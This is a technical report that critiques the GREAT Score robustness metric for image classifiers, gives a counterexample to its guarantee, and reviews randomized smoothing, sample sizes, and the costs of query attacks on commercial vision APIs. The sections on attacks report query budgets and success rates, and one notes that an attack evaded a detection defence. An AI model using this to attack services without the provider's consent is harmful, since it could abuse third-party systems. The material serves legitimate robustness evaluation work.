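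The penalty can change a model's rank. Augustin2020 had the second-highest overall score but ranked fifth by FP-GREAT because its class scores had the widest range.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust classifiers treat classes less equally, but this depends on the measure. Doubling every class score would double RDI but leave NRGC unchanged. By NRGC, the more robust classifiers treat classes more equally. The five classifiers with the highest overall scores had NRGCs of 0.105 to 0.142, and each of the other twelve had at least 0.177. A buyer who cares about absolute gaps might prefer RDI, but RDI is a poor basis for concluding that robustness and fairness conflict.

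RDI and WCR are also less useful with many classes. On ImageNet, all five classifiers had RDIs between 1.13 and 1.23, close to the maximum of 1.2533, and two had at least one class with a score of 0.000. Among 1,000 classes, a classifier will nearly always handle one very well and another very badly, and having few images per class exaggerates both extremes. The resulting penalty made FP-GREAT negative for all five classifiers, including the most robust.

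A low score for cats doesn't prove that images of cats are easier to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues compared logit margins with distances to the decision boundary for each class. In a strongly margin-consistent classifier, classes with smaller margins were also closer to the boundary, but in a weakly consistent one, the correlation varied widely between classes. A tester who finds a low margin for one class through an API should therefore attack some images from that class and some from a class with a higher margin before concluding that the first is more vulnerable.

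## Does GREAT Score guarantee robustness?

The theorem behind GREAT Score's guarantee is false as stated. Its published proof has a gap, and a classifier simple enough to check by hand is a counterexample. Ngnawé and colleagues had to attack a few hundred images to learn what a margin meant in a particular classifier. Li and colleagues claim that GREAT Score makes this unnecessary, because the theorem turns margins into guaranteed distances for any classifier. Without the theorem, GREAT Score would be just an average of margins multiplied by a constant.

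### The theorem

Li and colleagues define a classifier's true global robustness as its average minimal adversarial perturbation. Their Theorem 1 is that GREAT Score never exceeds this average on generated images:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g(G(z))\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\Delta_{\min}(G(z))\big]$$

Here $g$ is the local score and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the minimal adversarial perturbation in L2 distance. The theorem requires only that the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the latent codes come from a standard normal distribution. It sets no condition on the classifier's training or temperature, or on how abruptly its confidences change.

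They also make a stronger claim about single images, that each local score is a certified lower bound on that image's own minimal perturbation.

Under the theorem, Rebuffi_extra's score of 0.507 would mean that an attacker has to change the generated images by at least 0.507 on average to fool the model. That is about the size of the L2 changes that RobustBench allows. A tester would know this after 500 queries, without running an attack or seeing the model's weights.

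### How the proof works

The proof begins with the link between margins and Lipschitz constants, using a separate constant $L_k$ for the gap between the correct class $c$ and each other class $k$:

$$\Delta_{\min}(x) \;\geq\; \min_{k \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{L_k}$$

This step is sound, but a tester can't get $L_k$ from an API. CLEVER, an earlier robustness score, estimates the constant statistically, and Li and colleagues point out that the resulting score is therefore not a certificate.

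To avoid $L_k$, they use a lemma about averages. Take any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, and replace its value at each point with its average under Gaussian noise:

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+n)\big], \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

However abruptly $h$ jumps, the averaged function $H$ can change only gradually:

$$|H(x+u) - H(x)| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\lVert u \rVert_2$$

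With $\sigma = 1$, the constant is about 0.80. For example, if $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, $H$ is a smooth curve whose steepest slope is 0.40.

The lemma follows from Stein's lemma, which expresses the gradient of $H$ as an average of the noise multiplied by $h$:

$$\nabla H(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[n \cdot h(x+n)\big]$$

Since $h$ never exceeds 1, the slope in any direction is at most the average size of the noise in that direction, divided by $\sigma^2$. For Gaussian noise, this bound equals the constant in the lemma.

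GREAT Score is also an average under Gaussian noise, because the latent codes are random. Write $m(x)$ for an image's margin, with negative values replaced by zero, and $M$ for the mean of $m(G(z))$. Li and colleagues apply the lemma to $M$ and conclude that for any pixel change $\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[m(G(z)+\delta)\big] \;\geq\; M - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

The right side is positive as long as $\delta$ is smaller than the GREAT Score, $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,M$. The paper infers from this that no generated image has a minimal perturbation smaller than the score.

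### A latent shift is not a pixel change

The Gaussian noise in $M$ is in the latent code. What the lemma limits is therefore the effect of shifting every latent code by the same vector $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[m(G(z+u))\big] \;\geq\; M - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\lVert u \rVert_2$$

This inequality is correct, but it has $G(z+u)$ where the one in the proof has $G(z)+\delta$. Adding $u$ to $z$ makes the generator produce a new image, perhaps of the same cat with its head turned, while adding $\delta$ to $G(z)$ changes some pixels in the original image. The lemma doesn't connect these two kinds of change, and a generator with a hundred input numbers can't reproduce most of the possible changes to an image with 3,072 colour values.

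In the paper's 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues write $M$ as the margin function smoothed with Gaussian noise and leave out the generator. That would be right only if the generator returned the latent code itself as the image. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 correctly includes the generator in the smoothed function, but the lines that follow still add $\delta$ to the generated image.

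The score is an average, so it also doesn't guarantee that every image has a minimal perturbation at least as large as the score. A classifier can have a positive score even if it misclassifies some generated images, and the minimal perturbation of a misclassified image is zero by definition.

The theorem makes a claim only about the average, and its proof doesn't establish that claim. The inequality in the proof adds the same $\delta$ to every image, but an attacker chooses a different change for each one. Suppose images have a single pixel, and a classifier is right with a margin of 1 except in very thin bands of pixel values, which are 0.01 apart and take up 1% of the range. If the generated images are spread evenly over a range containing many bands, the mean margin is 0.99. Adding the same change to every image moves some into the bands and others out, so the mean margin hardly changes.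 But every image lies within about 0.005 of a band, so an attacker can move each one into the nearest band. With real classifiers, too, random noise may rarely cause a mistake even when a chosen change of the same size would.

### A one-pixel counterexample

There seems to be no published reply or correction on this point, so the following example is this report's own check of the printed proof.

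Suppose an image is a single pixel with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier has to say whether it is "dark" or "bright". It gives "bright" a confidence of 1 if the value is 0.5 or more, and otherwise gives "dark" a confidence of 1. The generator makes images close to the border:

$$G(z \mid \text{bright}) = 0.5 + 0.02\,\Phi(z), \qquad G(z \mid \text{dark}) = 0.5 - 0.02\,\Phi(z)$$

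Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a random latent code into a random number between 0 and 1. Bright images therefore have values between 0.50 and 0.52, and dark ones between 0.48 and 0.50.

The classifier gets every image right with a margin of 1, so its GREAT Score is 1.2533, the maximum. But lowering any bright image by 0.02 makes it "dark", and raising any dark image by just over 0.02 makes it "bright". The average minimal perturbation is 0.01, less than a hundredth of the score. The score is even larger than the largest possible change, which is 1 because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

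The example meets both of the theorem's conditions and is consistent with the correct inequality about latent shifts. The generator still makes bright images above 0.5 and dark ones below it no matter how far the latent codes move, so the mean margin stays at 1.

The same holds for images with more than one pixel. A classifier of ordinary photographs could base its prediction on one colour value and ignore the rest, and a change of just over 0.02 to that value would still be enough to change the prediction.

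A defender of the theorem might object that real networks don't jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. A smooth classifier has the same problem, though. Suppose the logit for "bright" exceeds the logit for "dark" by $w(x - 0.5)$, where $w$ is a weight, and the classifier applies softmax. To keep the images slightly away from the border, let the generator spread bright images evenly between 0.51 and 0.52, and dark ones between 0.48 and 0.49. The results depend on the weight:

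| Weight $w$ | GREAT Score | Average minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.786 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 1.253 | 0.015 |

All three classifiers agree on the label of every possible image, so they are equally easy to fool. Raising the weight from 1 to 1,000 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 1,000. The score is a valid lower bound in the first row but about 80 times too high in the last.

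The first row also shows when the bound holds. Multiplying a margin by 1.2533 is the same as dividing it by 0.80, so GREAT Score in effect assumes that no classifier's margin changes by more than 0.80 per unit of L2 change. If a classifier meets this condition, the margin-over-Lipschitz certificate proves the bound for every image. The condition holds with a weight of 1, where the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit, but not with a weight of 1,000, where it changes by up to 500 per unit. Someone testing a classifier through an API can't tell whether it meets the condition.

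### What the proof does support

Multiplying the correct inequality by 1.2533 shows that if every latent code shifts by the same vector, GREAT Score falls by at most the length of that vector. A classifier with a score of 0.507 would still score at least 0.407 after a shift of length 0.1. This bound limits how far an average can fall when the whole set of generated images changes, and it holds for any classifier and any generator.

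The guarantee isn't very strong. A random latent code with 100 entries typically has a length of about 10, and the guaranteed score reaches zero after a shift of 0.507, only about 5% of that length. The guarantee also applies only to the average score, so a small shift could still make the generator turn an image that the classifier got right into one that it gets wrong.

The condition Li and colleagues rely on, that the mean margin stays positive for shifts smaller than the score, does not guarantee robustness either. Because $m$ is never negative, the mean is positive whenever the classifier gets some share of the images right with a positive margin. A shifted normal distribution still covers the whole latent space, so a mean that is positive before the shift stays positive after a shift of any length.

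### Comparing the scores with attacks

Li and colleagues also tested the bound experimentally with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest L2 change that causes a misclassification. They attacked Rebuffi_extra on 20 randomly chosen generated images, and every local score was below the size of the change the attack found. Across 500 images, the mean scores of all 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers were also below the average CW perturbations.

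These results show that the scores were not obviously too high for these classifiers. They can't prove that the scores are lower bounds on the minimal perturbation, even for the 20 images, because an attack may overestimate that minimum. For example, an image could have a local score of 0.9 and a true minimum of 0.7. If the attack finds a perturbation of 1.2, the score passes the test even though it is too high.

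The choice of classifiers also made the test easier to pass. All 17 were trained to resist attacks, which tends to make confidences change more slowly as pixels change. Li and colleagues included only models with a robust accuracy above zero at a change of 0.5, which excludes the models most likely to break the bound. If an attack of size 0.5 can fool a classifier on every image, the classifier's average minimal perturbation is at most 0.5, so the score would be too high once the mean margin exceeded 0.40, a low margin for a confident classifier.

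The attack settings matter too. In a workshop paper from 2022, Li and colleagues ran the CW attack for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and reported much smaller perturbations than in the NeurIPS version, which used 200 steps and a learning rate of 0.005. The GREAT Scores were the same in both for 14 of the 17 classifiers, including the five in this table:

| Classifier | GREAT Score | Calibrated GREAT Score (NeurIPS) | Average CW perturbation (2022) | Average CW perturbation (NeurIPS) |
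|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 0.507 | 1.216 | 0.65 | 1.859 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.569 | 1.199 | 0.57 | 1.285 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.160 | 1.020 | 0.61 | 1.084 |
| Gowal2020 | 0.124 | 1.116 | 0.60 | 1.253 |
| Ding_MMA | 0.112 | 0.909 | 0.55 | 1.095 |

The calibrated scores are computed with a temperature fitted to attack results. Li and colleagues say this calibration narrows the gap between the score and the CW perturbations.

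In the 2022 figures, Augustin2020's score of 0.569 is almost equal to its average perturbation of 0.57, so a slightly stronger attack could have brought the average below the score. The calibrated scores of all 17 classifiers are well above the 2022 average perturbations, which range from 0.55 to 0.65. An average CW perturbation is an upper bound on the average minimal perturbation only if the attack succeeded on every image. If it did in 2022, and the images were the same, none of the calibrated scores is a lower bound on the average minimal perturbation.

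The constant in the averaging lemma is twice as large as it needs to be, which allows another check against the NeurIPS figures. The noise averages to zero, so subtracting ½ from $h$ doesn't change the gradient of $H$. The shifted function is never more than ½ in size, which halves the limit on the slope. With this sharper lemma, the same proof would "certify" twice the GREAT Score. For all 17 classifiers, the doubled calibrated score is higher than the average CW perturbation in the NeurIPS version. For Rebuffi_extra, it is 2.43, but the attack needed an average change of only 1.859. If this attack succeeded on every image, the proof's reasoning gives false results for real networks as well as for one-pixel images.

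When Li and colleagues plotted the share of images scoring above each threshold, the share fell to zero at perturbation sizes where many images still survived AutoAttack. They suggest that AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples. That is possible, since no attack finds everything, but a score that isn't a certificate gives no reason to expect such examples. In the one-pixel example, the gap would be reversed. The local scores would imply that all images survive a change of 1, but an attack of just over 0.02 would fool the classifier on every image.

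Shah and colleagues apply the theorem to each class separately and describe the lowest class score as a level of robustness guaranteed for every class. They don't prove the bound again, so their guarantee has the same gap. They warn that the bound may be loose for classifiers with poorly calibrated confidences. A loose bound would be too low but still safe to rely on, whereas the counterexample shows the score can also be much too high.

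On ImageNet, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.10 raised the GREAT Score of Salman_WRN50-2, the most robust of the five classifiers, from 0.545 to 0.800. If the theorem were true, both numbers would be valid bounds for the same classifier, and a tester could raise the supposed guarantee further just by lowering the temperature.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is an established way to get valid certificates using only a classifier's predicted labels. It relies on the same kind of averaging as the GREAT Score proof, but puts the noise in the pixels. The tester makes many copies of one image $x$, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and counts the labels that the classifier gives them. The most common label is the answer of a new, smoothed classifier:

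$$\hat{f}(x) = \arg\max_y \; P\big(f(x+n) = y\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A pixel change $\delta$ to the image moves the centre of the noise by exactly $\delta$. The step that fails in the GREAT Score proof is therefore valid here. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the second most common has probability $p_B$, no L2 change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

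can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 0.32.

The formula gives the right answer for the original one-pixel classifier. A pixel with a value of 0.51 stays above 0.5 in 51.6% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.25$, and in 69.1% at $\sigma = 0.02$. In both cases $R$ is 0.01, the true distance to the border.

The main cost is queries. The tester doesn't know $p_A$ and has to estimate it, and the certificate must allow for bad luck in the sample. The table shows the best possible case, in which every noisy copy gets the same label. The noise level is 0.25, and the certificate has a 99.9% confidence level:

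| Queries for one image | Certified L2 distance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

GREAT Score uses one query per image. Smoothing 500 images with 1,000 copies each would take 500,000 queries. If the labels are nearly balanced, even a small certificate needs many copies. For the pixel at 0.51, just showing that "bright" was the more likely label would take roughly 10,000 queries at the higher noise level but fewer than 100 at the lower one.

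A more basic limitation is that the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A customer who sends one clean photograph to the API gets the original classifier's answer, which could change after a much smaller alteration. To use the certificate, the customer would have to send many noisy copies of every photograph and take the most common answer. A classifier that hasn't learned to handle noise may also misclassify the copies, in which case the certificate might guarantee only that a wrong answer stays the same.

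### Smoothing in the latent space

The same method can certify an image against changes that a generator makes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, added the noise to the latent code:

$$\hat{f}_G(z) = \arg\max_y \; P\big(f(G(z+n)) = y\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The formula for the certified distance is the same as before, but the distance is now in the latent space. If $R$ is 0.2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every latent code within 0.2 of $z$. The averaging lemma supports this kind of claim, which is more useful than the one about GREAT Score because it concerns a particular image instead of an average over all of them. A tester could use this method through an API that returns only labels, because the tester runs the generator.

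A latent certificate still does not guarantee robustness to pixel changes. In the one-pixel example, the classifier correctly labels the images generated from every latent code for "bright". The probability $p_A$ is therefore 1 and the certified latent distance is unlimited, but a pixel change of 0.02 can fool the classifier.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used latent smoothing to compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose a class. Some earlier studies had found that concept bottlenecks made classifiers more robust, and others had found that they made them less robust. Both kinds of classifier in the new study used the same ResNet-50 network and received images from the same generator.

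They also smoothed over concepts. An added layer in their generator represents each image as a list of concepts, 15 for photographs of birds and 18 for a set of everyday objects and animals. The software flips each concept at random with a small probability, generates the changed images and counts the classifier's labels for them. The resulting certificate is a number of concepts, so a certificate of 2 means that no change to any two concepts can alter the smoothed classifier's label. For someone deciding whether to use a classifier, this may be easier to interpret than a distance in the latent space.

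The concept models had no general advantage over the ordinary classifier. Before any smoothing, their predictions on bird images changed more often than the ordinary classifier's at every tested size of latent or concept change, but only the difference for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the images of objects and animals, both kinds of classifier almost never changed their answers. The classifier with the better concept-based certificate differed between versions of the same task, so a certificate from one set of classes may not be a good guide to another.

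These certificates also don't show that the answers are right. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept only generated images on which the two classifiers agreed and used the shared answer as the label. If both classifiers mistook a generated sparrow for a finch, smoothing could certify "finch" as a stable answer. To certify correct answers, a tester would still have to check what each image shows.

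## How many images and queries are needed

A GREAT Score computed from 500 generated images would come out slightly different with another 500. This sampling error shrinks as the tester adds images. The score also has a generator error, which is the gap between the average over every image the generator could make and the average over real photographs. More images from the same generator don't reduce it. If $\hat{S}_G$ is the measured score, $S_G$ the average over everything the generator could produce, and $S_R$ the average over real photographs, then

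$$\hat{S}_G - S_R = \underbrace{(\hat{S}_G - S_G)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(S_G - S_R)}_{\text{generator error}}$$

Using more images doesn't reduce the error caused by images that don't show their labelled class, because a larger sample contains about the same share of them. The usual statistical guarantees limit only the sampling error.

### Two formulas for the number of images

Li and colleagues give such a guarantee in their Theorem 2. The sampling error is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of images $n$ satisfies

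$$n \;\geq\; \frac{32e\,\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718 and the logarithm is natural. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 128,000 images.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963 about averages of independent numbers with known limits, asks for far fewer. Local scores lie between 0 and $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so it requires

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\pi\,\log(2/\delta)}{4\epsilon^2}$$

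| Sampling error, with 95% confidence | Images under Theorem 2 | Images under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32,000 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 128,000 | 1,160 |
| 0.02 | 802,000 | 7,240 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 million | 29,000 |

The first number is always about 111 times the second. Theorem 2 has a large constant because it relies on an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that covers many functions besides averages, including some with no upper limit. The proof leaves out the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so its steps apply to the average margin. Putting the factor back would raise 128,000 to about 202,000. The theorem's claim still holds, because Hoeffding's inequality proves it with fewer images.

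With the 500 images that Li and colleagues used, Theorem 2 gives an error of up to 0.80, which is nearly useless for a score that can't exceed 1.2533. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.076, which is still large compared with the differences between classifiers. When the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers are ranked by GREAT Score, only one of the 16 gaps between neighbours is larger than 0.076. The top five scores run from 0.507 to 0.583, a range no wider than the possible error in a single score.

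### Narrower margins of error

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the local scores are 0 and half are at the maximum. Real scores usually vary less. If their standard deviation is 0.35, the usual large-sample formula ($1.96$ times the standard deviation, divided by $\sqrt{n}$) gives an error of about 0.03 for 500 images. Li and colleagues recomputed Rebuffi_extra's score with between 50 and 10,000 images and found it quite stable with 500 or more, which supports their choice of 500 better than their theorem does.

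Sending the same images to both classifiers also helps when comparing them. An image that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and subtracting the two scores image by image removes this shared variation. For example, Gowal_extra scored 0.534 and Rebuffi_extra 0.507, a gap of 0.027. If the differences on single images had a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the gap would be about 0.018, and the tester could conclude that Gowal_extra scores higher on this generator's images. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the error would be 0.035, and the tester could not be sure which classifier scores higher.

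All these formulas assume that the images are independent draws. Ten edits of one photograph provide less information than ten new images, because a classifier that gets one edit right will probably get most of the others right too. If results for edits of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 images made from 100 photographs provide only about as much information as 180 independent ones. The formulas don't apply to images that a search picked for their low margins, because the average result on those images depends on how extensive the search was.

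Attack results also have sampling error. Rebuffi_extra's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 87.2% on 500 generated images, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that ranking ImageNet classifiers by AutoAttack results on a random 10,000 of the 50,000 test photographs didn't always give the same order as using all 50,000.

### An error that stays

Augustin_WRN, one of the 17 classifiers, may be an example of generator error. It scored 0.583 on Li and colleagues' 500 generated images, but 0.483 in Shah and colleagues' evaluation, apparently on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling error of 0.017 for the photographs. Adding the sampling error for the generated images gives 0.093, slightly less than the difference of 0.100. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although some of it may be luck because it is the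 largest of the 17.

Generating a million images would cut the first sampling error to less than 0.002, but the result on generated images could still differ from the result on photographs by perhaps 0.1. A tester with a few hundred labelled photographs from the service's real use could learn more by scoring those than by generating another hundred thousand images.

### Scores for single classes

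Class scores need more images, because each uses only the images from its own class. There are also more chances for at least one of them to be badly wrong. Shah and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of $K$ classes and divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every class score is then within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi\,\log(2K/\delta)}{4\,n_k}}$$

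of its true value, where $n_k$ is the number of images in the class. For 10 classes with 1,000 images each, this is 0.069 at 95% confidence. For 1,000 classes with 50 images each, as in their ImageNet test, it is about 0.41.

RDI is the gap between the highest and lowest class scores. Both scores could be wrong, so the possible error doubles, to 0.14 for the 10 classes and 0.82 for the 1,000. Shah and colleagues' caption gives about 0.35 for 50 images per class, but their formula doesn't produce that figure for either a class score or the RDI.

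These errors weaken claims about the worst class, such as "cat" on CIFAR-10. Across the 17 classifiers, the widest gap between the lowest class and the next lowest was 0.118, for Augustin2020 (0.218 for "cat" and 0.336 for "dog"). Since each score could be off by 0.069, the gap could be off by 0.138, so the bound doesn't establish which class is worst for any of the 17. Many of the gaps are probably still real. If local scores within each class had a standard deviation of 0.35, a gap of 0.118 would be more than seven times its standard error. But the tester has to measure that standard deviation to draw this conclusion, because the published bound isn't enough.

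On ImageNet, the lowest class scores were between 0.000 and 0.009, and the bound allows true values of up to about 0.41. Picking the lowest of 1,000 estimates also tends to select classes whose sampled images happened to score low. Suppose every class had a true score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 among its images. With 50 images per class, the lowest measured score would typically be around 0.32 and the highest around 0.68. The RDI would be about 0.37 even though every class had the same true score.

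The measured RDIs on ImageNet range from 1.13 to 1.23, so subtracting the full 0.82 still leaves a gap of at least 0.3 for each of the five classifiers. Some ImageNet classes therefore do have much lower scores than others, but 50 images per class aren't enough to say with confidence which class is the lowest or how low it is. Reducing the error to 0.069 for all 1,000 classes would take about 1,750 images per class, or 1.75 million in total. Using the first 50 images to pick out a few classes that seem to score low, then testing only those with new images, would take far fewer. The new sample has to exclude the first 50 images, since a class may have been picked because those images happened to score low by chance.

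### Failure rates and zero failures

Failure rates are simpler because the classifier gets each image either right or wrong. If it fails on 25 of 500 images, the measured rate is 5% and the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Telling two similar classifiers apart takes many more images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 4%, a tester would need about 6,700 images for each classifier, or fewer if both receive the same images and tend to fail on the same ones.

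Sometimes the classifier makes no mistakes at all, and a tester might be tempted to report a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Images with no failures | The true failure rate could still be |
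|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the 500 images come from ten classes, 50 from each, the limit for any one class is 5.8%. The limit rises to 10% for a claim about all ten classes at once, because any of the ten samples could be misleading by chance.

The same reasoning improves on the 0.41 above for an ImageNet class with a score of 0.000. For the average of 50 images to round to 0.000, every local score must be below 0.025. If more than 18% of the class's images scored above 0.025, the chance of drawing none of them would be less than 0.05 divided by 1,000, which is small enough for the result to hold for all 1,000 classes at once with 95% confidence. The true class score is therefore at most about 0.25, even if every image above 0.025 has the maximum score.

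These limits apply only to random images from the same generator, not to changes that an attacker chooses. The $3/n$ rule also does not apply to an attack that fails after 1,000 queries on one image, because those queries depend on each other.

### Queries per image

A margin score or a failure rate needs one query per image. An attack that works through an API needs many, because it uses the replies to find which changes bring the image closer to a mistake. AutoAttack limits Square Attack to 5,000 queries per image. Li and colleagues allowed it only 100 when they checked one face-analysis model, which made the check practical but also much weaker.

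Early attacks showed that this could work at all. The 2018 attack on Google's Cloud Vision API is now mostly history. *GuidedRay* (2026) cites it among the field's earlier work, together with a 2017 attack called ZOO. Attacks have since become much cheaper. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested an attack that uses only the predicted label on four commercial image-labelling services. They compared it with ADBA, the strongest of the older label-only attacks in their other tests. Each colour value could change by up to 0.05, compared with about 0.03 on RobustBench's L∞ list for CIFAR-10:

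| Service | Older attack: success rate | Older attack: average queries | New attack: success rate | New attack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

The averages include only successful attacks, so they understate how many queries a test would need. If an attack succeeds on 75% of images with an average of 20 queries and stops after 50 on the rest, the average over all images is 27.5. *STROKE* (2026), another recent attack paper, avoids this problem by counting each failed attack at its full limit of 5,000 or 10,000 queries. Success can also be hard to interpret on a labelling service, where a new top label isn't always a mistake. Several labels may fit the same photograph, as with the tulip that was also a flower and a plant.

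Robust classifiers take more queries to attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, 75% within 200 and 97.5% within 1,000. On adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images and 21% of CIFAR-10 images within 1,000 queries. The attack therefore uses most of its queries to a robust classifier on images where it fails. A tester who sets a low query limit to save money will find it hard to tell a robust classifier from one that just takes more queries to break.

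Attacks can learn more from each reply if the API returns confidences. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to alter photographs, allowing up to 360 or 720 queries per image. The average accuracy of eleven classifiers fell from 89.4% to 21.3% with the smaller budget and 12.1% with the larger one. Four adversarially trained networks did no better, with accuracies of 15.5% and 9.6%. The attack had no limit on pixel changes, so these results can't be compared directly with Liu and colleagues' success rates.

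More queries don't always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues also tested a label-only attack that starts from an image of another class and moves it towards the original photograph. The attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries, but only to 45.2% with 7,200. The extra queries brought the images closer to the originals, right next to the decision boundary, and many returned to their original class when the researchers saved them in the usual 8-bit format. A tester should therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works on the saved file.

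A service can also detect that it is receiving many nearly identical images. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight, a defence that does this. It detected six older attacks on 95% to 100% of images, after an average of 2 to 11 queries, but their own attack could evade it. An attack-based test might therefore get the tester's account blocked unless the provider has agreed to the test. Unrelated generated images, each sent once, are unlikely to trigger this kind of defence.

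### What the queries cost

In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection as free for the first 1,000 images each month and $1.50 per thousand after that, up to five million images. If Square Attack used its full 5,000 queries on each of 500 images, it would send 2.5 million queries. The 2,499,000 beyond the free thousand would cost $3,748.50.

The table gives the same calculation for other tests, assuming that each takes place within one month and that the service returns the replies the method needs:

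| Test | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Margin score, 500 images | 500 | Free |
| Margin score, 1,160 images (error of 0.05 under Hoeffding) | 1,160 | $0.24 |
| Margin score, 1,000 images in each of 10 classes | 10,000 | $13.50 |
| Margin score, 128,000 images (error of 0.05 under Theorem 2) | 128,000 | $190.50 |
| Label-only attack on 500 images, 20 queries each | 10,000 | $13.50 |
| Attack using confidences on 500 images, 720 queries each | 360,000 | $538.50 |
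| Label-only attack on 500 images, 1,000 queries each | 500,000 | $748.50 |
| Square Attack on 500 images, 5,000 queries each | 2.5 million | $3,748.50 |

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* lists a price of $0.001 per image for the first million images each month, so 500 images cost $0.50 and 360,000 cost $360.

Almost any tester can afford an attack with 20 queries per image. This weakens the usual argument that attacks on an API cost too much, at least for classifiers that are easy to fool. The larger query budgets are still expensive, and they are also slow. At ten queries a second, 2.5 million queries take almost three days, and the provider could update the model in the meantime.

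General-purpose models that accept images cost slightly more per query. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) estimates that 121 queries for one image cost about $0.15 on GPT-5 and $0.21 on both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testing 500 images would therefore cost between $77 and $107, compared with less than a dollar at one query per image. Spending more doesn't guarantee a useful test, since an older attack in the same comparison succeeded on at most 2% of images even with 241 queries for each.

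### Run times

Li and colleagues also compared the computing time of GREAT Score and AutoAttack for the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers on one GTX 2080 Ti graphics card. GREAT Score took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, and AutoAttack took 3.6 to 61 seconds. For Rebuffi_extra, evaluating 500 images took about 19 seconds with GREAT Score and almost eight and a half hours with AutoAttack.

The paper describes the improvement as roughly 800 to 2,000 times, but its own table gives ratios from about 450 to 1,800, with eight of the 17 below 800. The improvement is still very large, and the time grows in proportion to the number of images. In a separate test on a ResNet-50, 500 images took 3.3 seconds and 2,000 took 13 seconds. At that speed, the 128,000 images of Theorem 2 would take about 14 minutes.

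This comparison is less relevant to someone testing an API, who couldn't run AutoAttack in full because it needs gradients. The realistic alternative is an attack that only sends queries. The saving is 5,000 to 1 against Square Attack at its limit, but only about 20 to 1 against the label-only attack on Google's service.

### Generating and checking the images

Li and colleagues do not count the resources needed to train the generator, because they use generators that others have already trained. That is reasonable for cats or faces, but someone testing a specialised service, such as one that classifies defects in circuit boards, might have to collect photographs and train a generator on them.

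Sampling an image from a small generator takes a fraction of a second, but methods that adjust a generator's internals are much slower. Dunn and colleagues' search, at one minute per image, would need more than eight hours for 500 images. Christensen and colleagues' method, at five minutes per image, would need about 42 hours. A tester can reuse the finished images on any number of services, whereas an attack needs new queries for each one.

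Human checking often costs more than the queries. Fazlija and colleagues recommend pay that works out to about 2.5 pence per judgement. At that rate, having two people check each of 500 images costs about £25, while Google charges nothing for that many queries. For 10,000 images, the checks would cost £500 and the queries $13.50. For 128,000 images, the checks would cost £6,400. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, which arranges human reviews, also charges per reviewer per image when the work goes to its crowdsourcing platform, and AWS recommends several reviewers per image.

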